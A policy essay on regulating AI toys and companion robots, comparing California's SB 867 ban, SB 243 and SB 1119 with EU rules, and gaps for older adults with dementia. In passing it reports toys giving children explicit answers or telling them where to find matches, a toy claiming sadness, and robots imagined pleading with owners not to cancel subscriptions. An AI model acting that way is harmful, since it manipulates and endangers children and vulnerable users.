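In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, Hinduja (2026) argues that a sales ban prevents researchers from learning how a year of ordinary use affects a child. He notes that the Cambridge researchers who watched 14 children play with an AI toy asked for enforceable standards, testing with children and clear labels, not a ban. He also thinks lawmakers have picked the wrong target, because SB 867 does not cover the conversational chatbots that teenagers use. In a national study he co-wrote, three in five US teenagers had used one, and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience.

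The research argument against SB 867 is only partly convincing. The bill has no research exemption, funds no research and doesn't require anyone to write a standard. But researchers can still study the toys where they remain on sale, and while California allowed the toys, no one produced a long-term study of whether children follow their advice.

Hinduja also argues that public scrutiny works, because FoloToy fixed its Kumma bear within weeks of bad publicity. But Alilo's bunny still gave explicit answers a year after the first tests. Scrutiny seems to work only on some companies, and only for toys that somebody tests.

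On influence, he mainly argues that attachment to a toy is normal and healthy, so the danger lies in what an AI toy says, which standards can control. Children have always loved stuffed animals, as he says, but an ordinary teddy bear can't ask a child who loves it to keep playing. If attachment makes a child more willing to do what a toy says, it makes bad content more dangerous, and regulators would have to consider the attachment as well as the words. No one knows whether it has this effect, which weakens both his reassurance and the supporters' alarm.

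An approval process would answer the objection about safe toys, but lawmakers would have to choose a pass mark. Showing that children almost never follow a dangerous instruction would require testing hundreds of children, so it would be easier to run thousands of tests on what the toy says, including in long conversations and after every update. A temporary ban would be easier to justify if the state used the four years to develop such a test.

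### Safeguards instead of prohibition

California already had a law that regulated companion chatbots without banning them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and to tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would think it was. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the operator must also tell them they are talking to AI, give a reminder at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent certain sexual content.

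These duties would have done little to stop a toy from telling a child where to find matches. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 867, goes much further. From 1 July 2027, operators that allow children to use a companion chatbot must assess the risks before releasing it and take reasonable measures to reduce them. By default, they must switch off the chatbot's memory of past conversations for younger children, with tightly controlled exceptions from age 16. They must also set default limits of an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

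Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- claiming to have emotions or to be conscious
- discouraging a child from taking breaks
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

Miko 3's talk of being sad would probably conflict with at least the first of these rules. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes SB 1119 as the only US law that requires operators of companion chatbots to document a comprehensive risk assessment for children and undergo independent child safety audits. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

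SB 1119 also weakens the Reason Foundation's prediction that lawmakers would be no closer to a framework when the ban ends. Unless lawmakers change SB 1119, its rules will apply to AI toys that return to shops in 2031. But the rules have gaps. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032, so smaller toymakers could sell for a year without one. The one-hour limit also might not have prevented Kumma's explicit answers, because PIRG's longer test conversations lasted between ten minutes and an hour.

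A ban prevents harm from new toys even if their makers are careless, but it also deprives families of the good ones. Allowing the toys with safeguards avoids that loss but exposes children to any risks the maker's assessment missed. A short ban is reasonable for toddlers, who can't report a problem and may not benefit from the toys. The case for a ban is weaker for a 15-year-old, who can use a similar chatbot on a phone.

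### Would it help to say that a robot is artificial?

Requiring disclosure is less restrictive than a ban, but it may not reach the people who most need it. SB 243 requires a general notice only if a "reasonable person" would mistake the chatbot for a human. Few people would mistake a talking doll for one, so a woman with dementia who believes her doll is a real child might never get a notice. A preschooler who plays for half an hour will not hear a reminder given every three hours.

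There is only indirect evidence on whether a notice would change what these users do, and most of it is discouraging. Children still saw Cog and Kismet as possible friends after learning how they worked, and some people with mild dementia treated PARO as a seal even though they knew it was a robot. In the medicine-reminder experiment, participants knew they were dealing with a robot, and most accepted the time it gave them.

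A notice might reduce normative influence, because a child who understands that a toy has no feelings has less reason to worry about making it sad. The notice would probably do little about informational influence, since some people trust a robot's records precisely because it is a machine.

Someone with memory loss may also forget the notice before the robot next speaks. A warning tied to the decision, such as "check this against your prescription", would be more useful than a general statement about what the robot is. SB 1119 improves on SB 243 by requiring notices in language and a format suited to children. It also requires operators to test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, but it doesn't require them to test whether children ignore bad advice.

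### The EU ban on exploiting vulnerable people

The EU's AI Act prohibits a few practices outright, including the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must be met:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
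3. The exploitation has the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

One of the Commission's examples is a toy that offers children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is an assistive robot that forces older people into activities and seriously harms their mental health. The ban covers products that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if the maker did not intend it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the penalties are severe, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly.

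Ordinary over-trust will often fall outside the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. Suppose a man with dementia takes a tablet an hour early because his reminder robot has the wrong time in its schedule. The robot is on the market and has changed what he did, but a mistake is not obviously exploitation, which the Commission describes as making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way. The early tablet may also do him no significant harm. If the robot had told him to take a dangerous double dose, the harm would be serious enough, but a regulator would still have to show that the robot exploited his dementia.

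The maker would be in a worse legal position if it knew about the problem. Under the guidelines, a company exploits poorer people if it knows its system unlawfully discriminates against them, foresees significant harm and doesn't correct the system. If regulators applied the same reasoning to disability, a company that kept selling the robot after learning that confused users followed its wrong doses might break the law. This is an inference, and the guidelines are not binding.

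Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under this provision, because anyone can be lonely. A company that preyed on lonely people could still violate a separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques, but that ban also requires significant harm. The European Commission says that making an AI companion human-like and engaging breaks neither ban unless it is also likely to cause serious harm, such as unhealthy dependence.

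### EU rules for toys

Most of the EU's more detailed rules for AI toys do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) replaces the 2009 toy-safety directive. According to a European Parliament summary, manufacturers must assess a toy's hazards before selling it and, where appropriate, should consider the health risks of digitally connected toys, including risks to mental health. This could give regulators a way to question a toy that pressures children to keep playing, although "where appropriate" is open to interpretation.

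The regulation came into force on 1 January 2026, but most of it will not apply until 1 August 2030, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems built into products such as toys will apply from 2 August 2028. Until then, the EU relies mainly on the old directive, consumer law and the AI Act's narrow bans. California will therefore keep AI toys off the market for much of the time that the EU allows them under older rules.

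### Adults outside toy law

Neither toy law protects adults. The EU regulation covers products for play by children under 14, according to EdLaw's *Subject matter, scope and definitions*, and SB 867 covers those for children under 16. In 2028, a Californian company could lawfully sell a talking doll designed for people with dementia even if it would be illegal to sell an almost identical doll for seven-year-olds.

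| Rule | Main dates | Would it protect an older adult with a companion robot? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 867 | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | No |
| SB 243 | Signed October 2025 | Partly: self-harm protocol, and a notice if a reasonable person would be misled |
| SB 1119 | Most duties from 1 July 2027 | Only if the operator doesn't check users' ages |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerability | Already applies | Yes, if all four conditions are met |
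| EU toy regulation | Largely from 1 August 2030 | No |

SB 1119 could unintentionally protect some adults, because an operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. But a company that sells robots to older people can easily avoid applying those protections by checking its users' ages. It would have good reason to, since few 80-year-olds would want a companion that kept no memory of conversations and stopped talking after two hours a day.

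### What other rules and carers can cover

Whether medical-device law applies to a robot for older adults usually depends on what its maker sells it to do. A company that sells a robot to diagnose or treat an illness may have to show regulators that it is safe and effective. If the company sells the same robot as a friend, it may not have to, even if owners ask the robot about their pills. SB 1119 makes a similar distinction, but only for children. Operators must try to stop a companion chatbot from diagnosing or treating a child unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and US regulators oversee it as a medical device.

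California's legislature also passed SB 903, which would forbid companies from offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots. Tobey and colleagues reported in mid-September 2026 that the bill was awaiting the governor's decision. The bill could stop a company from selling a robot as a therapist, but not from selling one that tells users the wrong time to take a pill.

Consumer law is better suited to sales pressure and false advertising. The European Commission notes that the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices have no significant-harm threshold. A misleading or aggressive practice can break these rules if it is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made. A robot that begged its owner not to cancel her subscription might therefore break consumer law even if its behaviour fell far short of what the AI Act bans. But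 these rules concern commercial decisions, so they are poorly suited to a robot's unintended error about a dose.

Care homes can control how residents use robots. A home that is responsible for giving out medicines remains responsible when a robot announces them, though the details depend on local law. Managers could have staff check the robot's schedule against each prescription, or could stop the robot from mentioning medicines at all. Inspectors could ask to see records of those checks. Nobody carries out such inspections in the homes of people who live alone, who may rely on their robots most.

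Public agencies that give robots to older people, as New York State does with ElliQ, could help fill this gap without a new law by setting conditions in their contracts. An agency could refuse to buy a robot until its maker had tested it with isolated or cognitively impaired people, and could require the maker to report serious errors and give notice before ending the service.

A family carer can check the robot's medicine schedule, control who may change it and return a robot that causes trouble. This works only if the carer has the time, the legal authority and enough doubt about the robot to check it. Isolated people may have no such carer, so a public programme could provide a named person who calls them once a week and reviews any changes to the schedule.

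Lawmakers could also adapt some of SB 1119's rules to cover adults, such as the rules against claiming emotions or asking for money to maintain a relationship. These would restrict companies without limiting how long an adult may talk to a robot. Stronger controls, such as requiring another person to approve changes, should depend on what the user can understand and check rather than on age. Many 80-year-olds can judge a robot's advice well, and some people with dementia are in their fifties.
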